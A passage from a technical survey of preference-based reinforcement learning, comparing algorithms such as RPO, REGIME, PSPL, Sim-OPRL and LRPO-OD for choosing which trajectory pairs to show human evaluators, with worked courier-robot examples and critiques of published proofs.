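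Both methods began with 20 labelled pairs and asked 20 more questions. The pool-based method chose from 280 pairs by the score

(0.5 − |p − 0.5|) × (distance to the nearest labelled pair + distance between the two trajectories)

where p is the current model's prediction. The first factor is another form of answer uncertainty, so nearly identical trajectories always score highly on it. El Hasnaouy and colleagues added the distance between the two trajectories to counteract this. Because they add the two distances instead of multiplying them, an identical pair can still get a high score if it is far from all the labelled pairs. In their tests, the sum gave the most consistent results.

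The synthesis method picks a starting state far from the earlier ones and runs two controllers from it. One uses the latest learned objective, and the method picks the other at random from a library of ten initial controllers and all those learned since. It does not calculate how informative the comparison will be. As the learned controller improves, it should win more comparisons, so the answers should become more predictable.

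With 40 labels, both methods produced better controllers than random selection from the pool. El Hasnaouy and colleagues also compared them with a controller trained on all 300 available labels, using 200 new starting states:

| Training data | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Preferred to the 300-label controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 labels, pool-based | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
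| 40 labels, synthesis | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |
| 300 labels | 8.86 | 17 | – |

The synthesis method did worse on settling time, the evaluator's main criterion. It still came close to an even split because it often tied on settling time and then won on peak force, which averaged about 40% lower in the tied cases. The pool-based method settled faster than the 300-label controller, but its peak force in tied cases was 10% higher.

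The count of 40 labels does not include all of the evaluator's input. In each round, El Hasnaouy and colleagues trained the objective from two starting points and kept the version whose controller had the shorter worst-case settling time in test runs. They acknowledge that a human evaluator would also have to compare the two controllers in every round.

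## Finding trajectories worth comparing

Choosing from a pool and constructing new pairs can both fail when the agent doesn't yet know how its environment behaves. Suppose the courier robot can reach the harbour district only by choosing the correct one of four directions at ten corners in a row. If it turns at random, it gets there about once in a million runs. Comparing a harbour run with a downtown run might be very informative, but the robot has no harbour run to compare.

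The agent must therefore choose policies that are likely to produce informative pairs. Let φ(π) be the average feature vector of the trajectories that a policy π produces. If the agent runs π and π′ once each, the expected feature difference between the two trajectories is φ(π) − φ(π′), but the actual difference also depends on chance.

### Optimism, and why it is intractable

To keep regret low, an optimistic algorithm picks the policy with the highest value that the confidence ellipsoid still allows. Given a comparison policy π′, it looks for the π that maximises

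⟨θ̂, φ(π)⟩ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), with x = φ(π) − φ(π′)

This is the pessimistic score for fixed archives with a plus sign in place of the minus. If the chosen policy turns out to be good, the agent loses little. If it turns out to be poor, its value must have been very uncertain, and the comparison reduces that uncertainty. An algorithm judged only on its final policy can drop the first term and look for policies with a large V⁻¹ norm of x.

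The maximum is hard to find. Each policy visits every combination of state and action with some average frequency. A policy's value under a fixed reward is linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Maximising a linear function over a polytope is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The V⁻¹ norm, however, is a convex function of the frequencies, so it can have separate peaks at many corners of the polytope. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, and the courier's town has about 10⁶⁰ of them. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that maximising a convex function over such a region is NP-hard in general, and that the exploration bonus is intractable even in MDPs with finitely many states and known dynamics.

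A route with two junctions shows why the usual methods fail. Suppose the only uncertain feature is the number of right turns minus the number of left turns, and the comparison policy averages zero. Turning right twice gives a difference of 2, turning left twice gives −2, and both are equally informative. One turn each way gives zero and reveals nothing. Dynamic programming starts by choosing the best turn at the last junction, but that choice depends on the turn taken at the first. An algorithm that improves its policy in small steps can also get stuck, because it moves toward the nearer optimum even if the other is better.

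With a single uncertain feature, the agent could solve the problem by calling the RL oracle twice, once with a reward for right turns and once with a reward for left turns. The V⁻¹ norm of x equals the largest value of ⟨θ, x⟩ over all weight vectors θ with θᵀVθ ≤ 1, so with more features the agent could in principle train a policy for every such θ and keep the one with the largest advantage over π′. A few hundred directions would cover the possibilities well for two features, but trying only two values for each of the 400 separate rewards in the courier's town would take 2⁴⁰⁰ calls.

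*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* describes two further obstacles for earlier optimistic algorithms. These algorithms search for rewards consistent with answers about whole trajectories, which takes time at least exponential in the length of an episode. They also keep a list of every policy that might still be optimal, and that list can be exponentially long.

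### Randomised Preference Optimisation

Instead of searching for the most favourable weights, an algorithm can draw weights at random. Randomised Preference Optimisation (RPO), the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, repeats five steps for T rounds:

1. It estimates the weights θ̂ from all answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It draws weights θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean αθ̂ and covariance β²V⁻¹. The setting α is 1 for low regret and 0 for pure exploration.
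3. It calls the RL oracle, which returns a policy within 1/√T of optimal for θ̃.
4. It runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and asks the evaluator which trajectory is better.
5. It adds x xᵀ to the design matrix V and the answer to the data.

The covariance V⁻¹ makes the drawn weights vary most in the directions that the comparisons have measured least. If no comparison has involved the harbour, the drawn weight for harbour visits will often be large and positive, and the oracle will then train a policy to go there, even if the algorithm has no existing harbour run to score.

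After ten comparisons of A with B and ten of C with D, the courier's estimate is (0.85, −1.69). The guaranteed β is far too large to be useful here, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used a β in their experiments that starts near 1 and grows like log t, which gives about 3 in this case. With that β, the drawn weights vary mostly in overall size. A typical draw is (1.7, −3.3), for which B is still the best of the five runs.

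With α = 1, about 13% of the draws make near-misses attractive enough for G to be the best run. With α = 0, the draws don't depend on the estimate, and G is best in 48% of them. A courier that explores this way would seek near-misses with pedestrians in nearly half its rounds, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

The exploration variant uses its T estimates of the weights only at the end, when it averages them and trains its final policy on the average.

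RPO leaves the exploration of unknown dynamics to the oracle. The main algorithm in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, which assumes linear dynamics, explores them itself by adding random noise to the estimated value of future states as well as to the reward weights. Where it has little data about a state and action, it replaces the estimated future value with the largest possible value. The noisy weights still define a reward for each step, so ordinary dynamic programming can find the policy. Dynamic programming could not do this with an optimistic bonus for whole trajectories.

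### Why a random draw is enough

The proof for the low-regret variant compares each round's policy πₜ with the comparison policy π′. Define

Δ(θ) = max over π of ⟨θ, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩

This is the largest advantage over π′ that any policy has under the weights θ. Let θ* be the true weights. If the oracle is exact, πₜ achieves the maximum for the drawn weights θ̃, and the loss from running it splits into two terms:

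V* − V(πₜ) = [Δ(θ*) − Δ(θ̃)] + ⟨θ̃ − θ*, φ(πₜ) − φ(π′)⟩

The second term is the error from using the drawn weights θ̃ instead of the true weights θ* to compare the two policies the robot runs. With high probability, θ* lies in the confidence ellipsoid around θ̂, and θ̃ lies in the same ellipsoid scaled up by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. The error is therefore at most about β√d times the V⁻¹ norm of φ(πₜ) − φ(π′).

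The first term is zero or negative whenever the draw is optimistic, meaning that Δ(θ̃) is at least Δ(θ*). An optimistic algorithm guarantees this in every round by its intractable search. A random draw achieves it with a fixed probability, for the following reason:

1. Δ is a maximum of linear functions of θ, so it is convex. Its highest value on the ellipsoid therefore occurs at some point on the surface.
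2. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane. So Δ is at least as high as this maximum everywhere beyond the plane that touches the ellipsoid at that point.
3. In every direction, the standard deviation of the draw equals the half-length of the ellipsoid. The draw therefore lands beyond the plane whenever a standard normal variable exceeds 1.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a lower bound of 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 8.6%, for this probability. The exact probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1 is 15.9%, so draws are optimistic more often than the bound guarantees. The convexity that makes the exact maximum hard to find also makes a random draw more likely to exceed it.

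In the remaining rounds, the first term can be positive. But at least 8.6% of the possible draws are optimistic, so the average uncertainty over optimistic draws is at most about 12 times (1/0.086) the average over all draws. The proof uses this to bound the first term, like the second, by a multiple of the uncertainty about the pair the robot compares.

The last step is to add up the uncertainty over all rounds. Asking about a pair with feature difference x multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x. For the courier, twenty questions raised the determinant from 1 to 621. Because features are bounded, the logarithm of the determinant can grow only like d log T, so the squared uncertainties sum to at most about d log T, and only a few rounds can be very uncertain. For example, the V⁻¹ norm of the pair C and D starts at 4.5 and falls to 0.98 after the pair is compared once and 0.70 after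 it is compared twice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties sum to at most about √(dT log T). Multiplying this sum by β√d, where β is of order √(κd), gives a total regret of order √(κd³T), ignoring logarithms.

The robot observes only single trajectories, but the regret depends on averages over many trajectories. The norm of an average difference is at most the average of the norms of the individual differences, and by a concentration inequality, the observed norms are unlikely to stay much smaller than their expected values for long.

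A similar argument covers pure exploration. The loss of the final policy depends on how uncertain the robot is about the comparison between that policy and the optimal one, and it knows neither policy while it explores. By the triangle inequality, the uncertainty about any pair of policies is at most twice the largest uncertainty about any policy compared with π′. Weights drawn from a distribution centred on zero have at least an 8.6% chance of producing a policy whose advantage under those weights is as large as that maximum. So if the average uncertainty about the pairs the robot runs becomes small, the uncertainty about every other pair must be small too.

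Because the V⁻¹ norm doesn't depend on how predictable an answer is, the exploring courier will often compare B with G. The factor κ in the bound accounts for such questions.

### Which policy to compare with

The simplest way to get a pair is to run the current policy twice, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. The two trajectories then have the same expected features and differ only by chance. As the policy becomes more deterministic, they become more alike. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* therefore recommends sampling one trajectory from the latest policy and the other from an older policy.

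The proof's tangent-plane argument also requires the comparison policy π′ to be independent of the current draw, and the previous round's policy satisfies this condition. If π′ were always the same as the new policy πₜ, Δ(θ̃) would be zero for every draw, because πₜ is the best policy for the drawn weights and no policy would have a positive advantage over it. No draw could then be optimistic unless πₜ was already optimal.

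A fixed comparison policy is also independent of the draw, but it adds the same loss in every round, like the fixed reference in the Preference-to-Reward Interface. If each new policy is instead compared with the previous one, both sides of the comparison improve as the policies do. Each policy then runs in two consecutive rounds, so the total loss is roughly twice that of running each new policy once.

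Pairing consecutive policies wastes some questions. In the earlier courier example, the courier gives a near-miss a weight of −6 or −2 with probability 45% each, and −0.5 with probability 10%. B is the best run for the first two weights and C for the third. If the courier draws weights from this distribution in every round, two consecutive draws lead to the same run 82% of the time. In the other 18% of rounds, it compares B with C, the pair that best reveals what it should do. It finds this pair without scoring any candidates, but it should not ask the evaluator anything when both draws lead to the same run.

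The rule in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* avoids such questions. After running both policies, the algorithm computes how much the return difference is expected to vary between two independent draws of the weights. It asks the evaluator only if this amount exceeds a threshold. For normally distributed weights, the amount is proportional to the V⁻¹ norm of x, so the rule skips pairs for which that norm is small. Skipped pairs still require interaction with the environment, but no answer from the evaluator.

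### Collecting every pair before the first answer

In the algorithms so far, the agent explores, asks and retrains in turn, so the evaluator often has to wait. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploring from asking. Their algorithm, REGIME, works as follows:

1. It explores without any reward until it has a model of the dynamics that is accurate on average under every policy. An existing algorithm for reward-free exploration does this part.
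2. It uses the model to predict the average features φ(π) of each policy. It finds the two policies whose predicted difference has the largest V⁻¹ norm, adds this difference to V, and repeats the search N times.
3. It runs each of the N chosen pairs of policies once in the real environment.
4. It sends all N pairs of trajectories to the evaluators, who can answer in parallel.
5. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for them in the model.

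The second step needs no answers because V depends only on the feature differences. It is also the intractable step, because it maximises the V⁻¹ norm over all pairs of policies, which is hard even when the dynamics are known.

The search is easy for five courier policies that always produce A, B, C, D and G respectively. Starting from V = I, REGIME first chooses B against G, then C against D, then C against G. The evaluator's answers to the first and third questions are almost certain. An algorithm that used the answers would predict from B beating G that C would also beat G, and would choose a different third question. REGIME can't do this because it fixes its whole list before it gets any answers.

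In return, REGIME can reuse the recorded trajectories for many evaluators. If another town's residents mind near-misses less, it can ask them about the same pairs and learn their weights without another run, as long as their rewards depend on the same features. The number of answers the guarantee requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states, because learning the dynamics takes no answers.

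The exploration variant of RPO could also record all its pairs before asking for any comparisons, because its draws have mean zero and covariance β²V⁻¹, neither of which depends on the answers. It would find each new policy with one call to the RL oracle instead of REGIME's search.

Zhan and colleagues also adapt REGIME to evaluators who compare the advantages of two actions in the same state. The agent then has to reach only one informative state instead of producing two informative trajectories, and the preference curve has to cover only the differences between single actions. If no turn lowers the courier's return by more than 2, κ is about 10, compared with 163,000 for the return difference between B and G. But the evaluator must judge what the best policy would achieve after each turn, which is much harder than saying which of two finished runs went better.

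### Starting from an imperfect rater's archive

An archive of comparisons often exists before the agent starts to explore, but the rater who made them may have had the wrong priorities. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rater by two numbers, s and b. The rater's own weights ϑ come from a normal distribution around the true weights θ, with standard deviation s for each weight. The rater prefers τ to τ′ with probability σ(b⟨ϑ, x⟩). A small s means the rater knows the true reward well, and a large b means the rater answers consistently.

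Suppose the archive's rater gives a near-miss a weight of −1 instead of −2, and b is 1. This rater prefers C to D 88% of the time, while someone with the true weights would choose each half the time. An algorithm that assumes the rater has the true weights will become increasingly certain of the wrong weight. Agnihotri and colleagues treat θ and ϑ as separate unknowns, so their posterior for θ stays about as wide as s however many answers it includes, unless the prior was already narrower.

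Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) starts with a normal prior for the reward weights and a prior for the transition probabilities. The archived answers update the prior for the weights, and the archived trajectories update the prior for the transitions by showing where each action led. In every episode, the algorithm draws two guesses from the posteriors, each covering both the dynamics and the reward. It computes the best policy for each guess, runs both policies, asks which trajectory is better, and updates the posteriors. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable dynamics and reward.

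Novoseller and colleagues had already used two independent draws from the posterior in Dueling Posterior Sampling. When the posterior is wide, the two resulting policies tend to differ and the robot explores. As it narrows, they agree more often. Because the draws are independent, each policy is a valid comparison for the other in the sense used in RPO's proof. PSPL adds a model of the rater's competence and focuses on the final policy instead of regret during learning. However, it queries the rater in every episode, even when both draws lead to the same policy.

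The practical version of PSPL only approximates draws from the posterior. It keeps each online comparison with probability 0.75 and each archived one with probability 0.6, adds random noise to the prior, and finds the most probable parameters given the altered data and prior. Doing this twice with different random choices gives the two guesses. The designer has to estimate s and b.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested PSPL on two standard control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar. The final policies were better when the archive was larger, the rater knew the reward better or the rater answered more consistently. PSPL also outperformed Dueling Posterior Sampling, which received the same archive. A third algorithm did worse than PSPL too, but it started without the archive, so that comparison is weak evidence of how well PSPL explores.

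Their theoretical guarantee is less convincing. It bounds the final policy's loss by a quantity that falls like 1/√K over K episodes and is smaller for a better archive. But the printed formula for the rater's error rate appears to have a sign error, because it gives a lower rate when the rater knows less about the reward. With the sign reversed, a large archive from an imperfect rater would no longer guarantee a good policy. The same rater also answers the online questions in the model, so further comparisons cannot reveal how the rater's weights differ from the true ones. A courier that learns from someone who underestimates near-misses can explore the whole town and still drive too fast. The bound is therefore most credible when the rater is close to an expert.

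### Comparing simulated trajectories

In some applications the agent cannot explore. A hospital, for example, has records of past treatments but will not let an algorithm try new ones on patients. Doctors can still answer questions, so the algorithm must decide which trajectories to show them.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) selects pairs of clips from the existing records, learns a reward from the preferences between them, and trains a policy on the records with that reward. The method, OPRL, needs no interaction with the environment, but it can compare only recorded behaviour. If the best treatment combines steps from several patients' records, the records contain no complete example of it to compare.

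*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the records to build a model of the dynamics and asks about trajectories simulated in that model. Its method, Sim-OPRL, trains several neural models of the dynamics and several of the reward, then trains a policy in simulation for each reward model. It runs these policies in simulation and picks the two trajectories, from different policies, whose comparison the reward models disagree on most.

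Sim-OPRL is optimistic about the reward, trying any policy that is best under some plausible reward model, but pessimistic about the dynamics, subtracting a penalty wherever the dynamics models disagree. Doctors can resolve uncertainty about what counts as a good outcome, but they cannot fill gaps in the records by comparing simulations, so questions about treatments whose effects the model cannot predict would mostly waste their time. When it trains the final policy, Sim-OPRL subtracts penalties for both kinds of uncertainty.

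Using one policy per reward model also avoids the intractable search. The ensemble provides a small sample of the policies that are optimal under some plausible reward, much as RPO's random draws do, though in theory the method should consider all of them.

Pace and colleagues prove that OPRL needs recorded trajectories that cover the optimal policy well enough to learn both the dynamics and the reward, while Sim-OPRL needs this coverage only to learn the dynamics, because its questions cover the relevant behaviour. Errors in the learned dynamics still increase the number of answers Sim-OPRL needs. If these errors alone reduce the policy's value by ε_T, limiting the total loss to ε takes a number of answers proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)². When they account for half the permitted loss, Sim-OPRL needs four times as many answers as it would with a perfect model.

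The table shows the average number of answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the results for an algorithm that can run its policies in the real environment.

| Task | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | With real interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
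| MiniGrid, four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

On the three middle tasks, simulation needed 23% to 30% fewer answers than choosing the most uncertain recorded pairs. It needed 65% fewer on the sepsis task and 87% fewer on the Star MDP, a small artificial problem. Real interaction needed even fewer answers than simulation on every task except the Star MDP, partly because it also improves the model of the dynamics. In additional tests on the Star MDP, Sim-OPRL did worse without the penalty for uncertain dynamics. It generally needed fewer answers when the recorded behaviour was closer to optimal, but it could not easily learn the reward from records of only optimal behaviour because they were too uniform.

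A doctor's preference for one simulated course of treatment over another is evidence about the reward even if neither could happen to a real patient. Pace and colleagues also see an advantage for privacy, since the doctors don't need to look at real patients' records. But learning from these preferences assumes that doctors judge simulated patients by the same standards as real ones. If they find a sequence of symptoms implausible, they may choose the more believable trajectory instead of the one with the better outcome, and the algorithm would mistake that for a preference about treatment.

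## Choosing a batch of pairs by experimental design

Randomised Preference Optimisation needs an answer in each round before starting the next, so several evaluators could not work in parallel. An algorithm that sends out pairs in batches avoids this, but it has to choose several pairs before it receives an answer to any of them.

### Why the highest scores make a poor batch

The simplest method is to rank all candidate pairs by an acquisition rule and ask about the top b, but those pairs can be redundant. In the courier example, a delivery is again worth 1 and the weight of a near-miss is equally likely to be −3, −2, −1, 0 or +1. B against G has the highest information gain, 0.59 bits. B against a run with four near-misses and no deliveries comes next with 0.51 bits, ahead of C against D with 0.44. The top two pairs pose almost the same question, so asking about both yields 0.71 bits in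 total, while asking about B–G and C–D yields 0.91.

*APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, offers several ways to choose a varied batch. Each first shortlists the highest-scoring pairs, to exclude uninformative ones, and then looks for variety within the shortlist. One method clusters similar pairs and selects the most central pair from each cluster. Another, successive elimination, finds the two most similar pairs, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until b pairs are left. According to *APReL*, successive elimination often yields the most learning per answer of these methods.

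*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) got its best results with a determinantal point process, which weighs informativeness and variety in a single formula. The process gives each possible batch a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix built from the queries' scores and similarities. For two queries with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the determinant is

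q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

If s is the cosine of the angle between the two feature differences, the factor 1 − s² is 0.007 for the two near-duplicates above and 0.993 for B–G with C–D. For two identical queries, s = 1 and the factor is 0, so the process never puts the same query into a batch twice.

All these methods score each query separately and then correct for overlap. With the design matrix V = λI + Σ x xᵀ, an algorithm can score a whole batch at once.

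### D-optimal design

A D-optimal design is the set of measurements that maximizes the determinant of the design matrix V. The idea comes from experimental design, a field of statistics that goes back to Kirstine Smith's work in 1918. The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to β^d/√det V, so for a fixed radius β, a larger determinant means a smaller set of plausible weights. The courier's twenty answers raised the determinant from 1 to 621, which shrank the area of the ellipse by a factor of about 25.

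Maximizing the determinant favors varied questions without a separate rule for variety, because each question multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x. Once V contains one comparison of B with G, xᵀV⁻¹x is small for any similar pair, so adding such a pair raises the determinant only a little.

When the number of questions is large, a design can be described by the share π(x) of questions that goes to each pair x. Let M = Σ π(x) x xᵀ. In any design, the average of xᵀM⁻¹x over the questions asked is exactly d, the number of features, so the value for the worst-measured pair is at least d. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design is D-optimal, meaning it maximises the determinant of M, exactly when this largest value equals d. After n questions in the proportions of a D-optimal design, no pair has a V⁻¹ norm above √(d/n), so the design that minimises the volume of the ellipsoid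 also minimises the largest uncertainty about any return difference.

The theorem also gives a quick test of whether a design is optimal. Suppose the courier robot can compare any two of A, B, C, D and G, and divides its questions equally between C–D and B–G. Then xᵀM⁻¹x is 2 for both of those pairs but 2.07 for C–G, so the design is not quite optimal. The best design gives C–G 3.7% of the questions, C–D 48.8% and B–G 47.5%. This raises the determinant of M only from 144 to 144.2, so the equal split was good enough in practice.

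M depends on feature differences and not on feedback, so an algorithm can compute the whole design before collecting any feedback. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) applies this to lists, where an evaluator ranks K answers to each of L questions and the learner can request only a limited number of rankings. One ranked list measures several feature differences at once, so the paper generalises the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from vectors to matrices. It bounds the errors of the resulting rankings and conjectures, without proof, that the method is near optimal.

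Ignoring the answers can also waste questions. The optimal design above spends almost half its questions on B against G, which the evaluator answers the same way more than 99.999% of the time. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects to designs based on Σ x xᵀ because the information in an answer also depends on the slope of the preference curve, so a design that leaves out the slope need not be optimal. With the courier's true weights, replacing B–G by B–D in the equal split makes the determinant of the Fisher information about 475 times larger. The robot would have to ask about 22 times as many questions to get the same precision from the original split.

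The slope depends on the unknown weights, so *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* maximises a determinant computed from estimated weights. This works well once the estimate is reasonable, but until then a badly wrong estimate can lead the method to skip the pairs that would correct it, a problem the plain determinant does not have.

### LRPO-OD

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues combine D-optimal design with random exploration in an algorithm called Lazy Randomized Preference Optimization with Optimal Design (LRPO-OD). The agent keeps two matrices. V covers the questions the evaluator has answered. W starts as a copy of V and also includes every pair the agent has recorded since, as if the evaluator had judged each of them once. The algorithm works as follows:

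1. In each round, it draws weights from a normal distribution around the current estimate with covariance β²V⁻¹, and an RL oracle trains a policy on them.
2. It runs this policy and a comparison policy once each, stores the two trajectories without a label, and adds x xᵀ to W.
3. It repeats these steps, without changing V or the estimate, until det W exceeds (1 + C) det V for a constant C that the designer has chosen.
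4. It then selects questions from the stored pairs. It repeatedly takes the pair that raises det V the most, which is the pair with the largest V⁻¹ norm, and adds its x xᵀ to V.
5. It stops selecting when det V reaches det W, or when it has selected as many questions as there are stored pairs.
6. The evaluators answer all the selected questions, in parallel if there are several evaluators. The algorithm re-estimates the weights, trains a new comparison policy on them, and starts the next batch.

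The updates are "lazy" because the algorithm waits until the stored pairs could provide a fixed amount of information. If the drawn weights keep leading to the same run as the current estimate, x is zero, W does not change, and the algorithm asks the evaluator nothing. The unbatched algorithm would ask an uninformative question in each of those rounds.

LRPO-OD falls between that algorithm, which uses every answer immediately, and Zhan and colleagues' REGIME, which records all its pairs before receiving any answers. It saves the evaluator time but doesn't save computing time, since the RL oracle still has to train a policy in every round and one more for each batch.

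### Fewer questions by asking some of them twice

Suppose V = I, C = 10, and the robot records nine pairs that differ by one delivery, with x = (1, 0). This brings det W to 10, which is not enough to start a batch. The tenth pair differs by one near-miss, with x = (0, 1), and det W jumps to 10 × 2 = 20. The robot now selects its questions:

| Question | Differs by | Diagonal of V | det V |
|---|---|---|---|
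| 1 | a delivery | 2, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | a near-miss | 2, 2 | 4 |
| 3 | a delivery | 3, 2 | 6 |
| 4 | a near-miss | 3, 3 | 9 |
| 5 | a delivery | 4, 3 | 12 |
| 6 | a near-miss | 4, 4 | 16 |
| 7 | a delivery | 5, 4 | 20 |

Seven questions are enough to match the determinant from labelling all ten pairs. The four questions about deliveries can use four different pairs. Only one pair has a near-miss, so the evaluator has to judge that pair three times.

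Leaving out any pair with a nonzero x lowers the determinant, so a selection of distinct pairs can reach det W only if it includes every such pair. Stopping early can therefore save questions (other than those with x = 0) only if the algorithm may ask about the same pair more than once. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues allow this by assigning each pair a whole number of questions.

The model assumes that each repetition gets an independent answer. If the evaluator remembers the first answer and repeats it, the three questions about the near-miss provide only as much information as one. The diagonal of V should then be 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 4, and the determinant 10 instead of 20. The robot would have less information than if it had asked about all ten pairs, and its confidence interval for the weight of a near-miss would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. Experiments with people are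 needed to determine whether their repeated answers are independent. An agent can avoid the problem by recording new trajectories with similar features, though this requires more interaction.

The savings are largest when most pairs are nearly useless. If the nine common pairs differed by only (0.1, 0), labelling everything would give a determinant of 2.18. Asking about the near-miss once gives 2, and asking again gives 3, so two questions replace ten. The second question is needed only to pass the threshold. A designer who distrusts repeated answers could lower the threshold slightly, for example to 85% of the increase in log det, and stop after one question. The regret bound would still hold, with a somewhat larger constant.

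### The guarantee, and a gap in its proof

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of LRPO-OD over T rounds is at most of order

√( (1 + C) κ d³ T log³(dT/δ) )

This is the bound for the unbatched algorithm times √(1 + C). The extra factor comes from using an old V throughout a batch. When the agent draws its next weights, det W has grown by a factor of at most 1 + C, so the squared V⁻¹ norm of any pair is at most 1 + C times what it would be with an up-to-date matrix.

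The proof also has to account for a different comparison policy. The unbatched algorithm compares each policy with the one from the previous round, whereas LRPO-OD uses the best policy under the latest estimate throughout a batch. No other policy is better under that estimate, up to the oracle's error, so the comparison policy's true value can fall below the newly trained policy's by at most the estimate's error in the difference between their values. The same confidence ellipsoid bounds this error.

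The number of batches is small because the determinant cannot grow very fast. If no feature difference is longer than X, det V is at most (λ + TX²/d)^d after T questions. If every batch multiplies it by at least 1 + C, the number of batches is at most

d log(1 + TX²/(λd)) / log(1 + C)

which is of order d log T. With the courier's two features, C = 1, λ = 1 and X² = 29 (B against G), this gives at most 27 batches in 1,000 rounds and 34 in 10,000.

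The published proof of this count contains a mistake, although it has little effect on the result. Choosing the best set of questions exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, so step 4 approximates it with greedy selection. Because log det has diminishing returns, greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. The proof applies this factor to the determinant instead of its logarithm, and concludes that every batch multiplies det V by at least (1 + C)/(1 − 1/e). But the guarantee holds only for the logarithm. If labelling every pair would multiply the determinant by 1,024, greedy selection is guaranteed to multiply it by only 1,024^0.63, or about 80.

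Applying the guarantee to the gain in log det since the last update repairs the argument. The algorithm could label every stored pair once, which would raise log det by more than log(1 + C). Greedy selection therefore raises log det by at least 63% of log(1 + C) in each batch, even if it runs out of questions before reaching det W. The limit on the number of batches grows by a factor of 1.58, from 27 to 43 for the courier's 1,000 rounds, but is still of order d log T.

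The regret bound needs the same correction. Its proof adds up the squared uncertainties in each batch, and this sum is at most a constant times log det W − log det V. When greedy selection achieves 63% of that difference, the difference is at most 1.58 times the actual increase in log det V. Over all T rounds, these increases add up to a total of order d log T. The published proof compares the logarithms instead of their increases, and the logarithms don't add up in this way. With the correction, the regret bound holds up to a constant factor.

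The number of questions that can be answered in parallel depends heavily on the number of features, d. If the questions cover all directions in feature space about evenly, the determinant grows like the d-th power of the number of answers, so doubling it takes 41% more answers when d = 2 but only 0.17% more when d = 400. After 1,000 answers, a courier with two features would collect about 400 pairs for its next batch. A courier that learns a separate reward for each of the town's 400 combinations of corner and direction would collect about two, so its evaluators would answer almost one question at a time. A larger C makes the batches bigger, but with 400 features, a batch that adds 41% more answers would require 1 + C = 2²⁰⁰.

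The regret bound does not show how many comparisons the design saves. In the worst case, any algorithm with regret of order √T needs on the order of T comparisons, so any saving depends on favourable features of the task.

### The cart-pole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole by pushing left or right. A program generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward. Training lasted 30 rounds, with five pairs of trajectories per round, each 150 steps long, and the researchers repeated it with 10 random seeds. They used C = 1, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, took the place of the RL oracle. They compared three variants:

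| Variant | When it asks | What it asks about | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Every round | Every pair | 150 |
| LRPO | In batches | Every pair | At most 150 |
| LRPO-OD | In batches | Pairs chosen by the design | Significantly fewer than the others |

All three performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward, and LRPO-OD reached the highest reward. The final policies of the pure-exploration variants were also competitive, and LRPO-OD again needed the fewest comparisons. As expected, the policies these variants ran during training were poor.

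PPO with the true reward used 4,915,200 reward evaluations, while the preference-based algorithms used at most 150 yes-or-no answers but needed much more computation. They ran 30 PPO updates in each of 30 rounds, or 900 in all, while the baseline appears to have run 50. Replacing millions of reward values with a few dozen answers is worthwhile despite the extra computation when simulation is as fast as it was here, where a full run took under three minutes on one desktop machine.

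The experiment shows that batching and selecting questions need not make the policy worse. It is weaker evidence for D-optimal design, because no variant used a random selection of the stored pairs. Balancing a pole is easy, and if it required fewer than 150 answers, a random third of those answers might have worked just as well. The saving may also be smaller with a person, who may not answer a repeated question independently each time, as a program can.

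### Designing the policies too

LRPO-OD can choose only among pairs it has already drawn at random. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2025) instead applies experimental design to the policies that generate the trajectories. Its method, ED-PBRL, assumes the transition probabilities are known and computes K policies whose trajectories should be as informative as possible when the evaluator picks the best of the K.

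Searching for the pair of policies with the largest V⁻¹ norm is intractable, as the previous section explained, because it means maximising a convex function. ED-PBRL has a concave objective instead, which has no inferior peaks where an optimiser could get stuck. It describes each policy by how often it visits each state at each step, and estimates the information at one step as

(1/K) Σ_q E_q[φφᵀ] − m mᵀ

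where E_q is the average over the states that policy q visits, φ is the feature vector of a state, and m is the average of φ over all K policies. This measures how widely the visited states are spread. A policy gets credit for variety in its own behaviour as well as for differing from the other policies, so the optimiser can move gradually from one kind of behaviour to another through random mixtures of the two.

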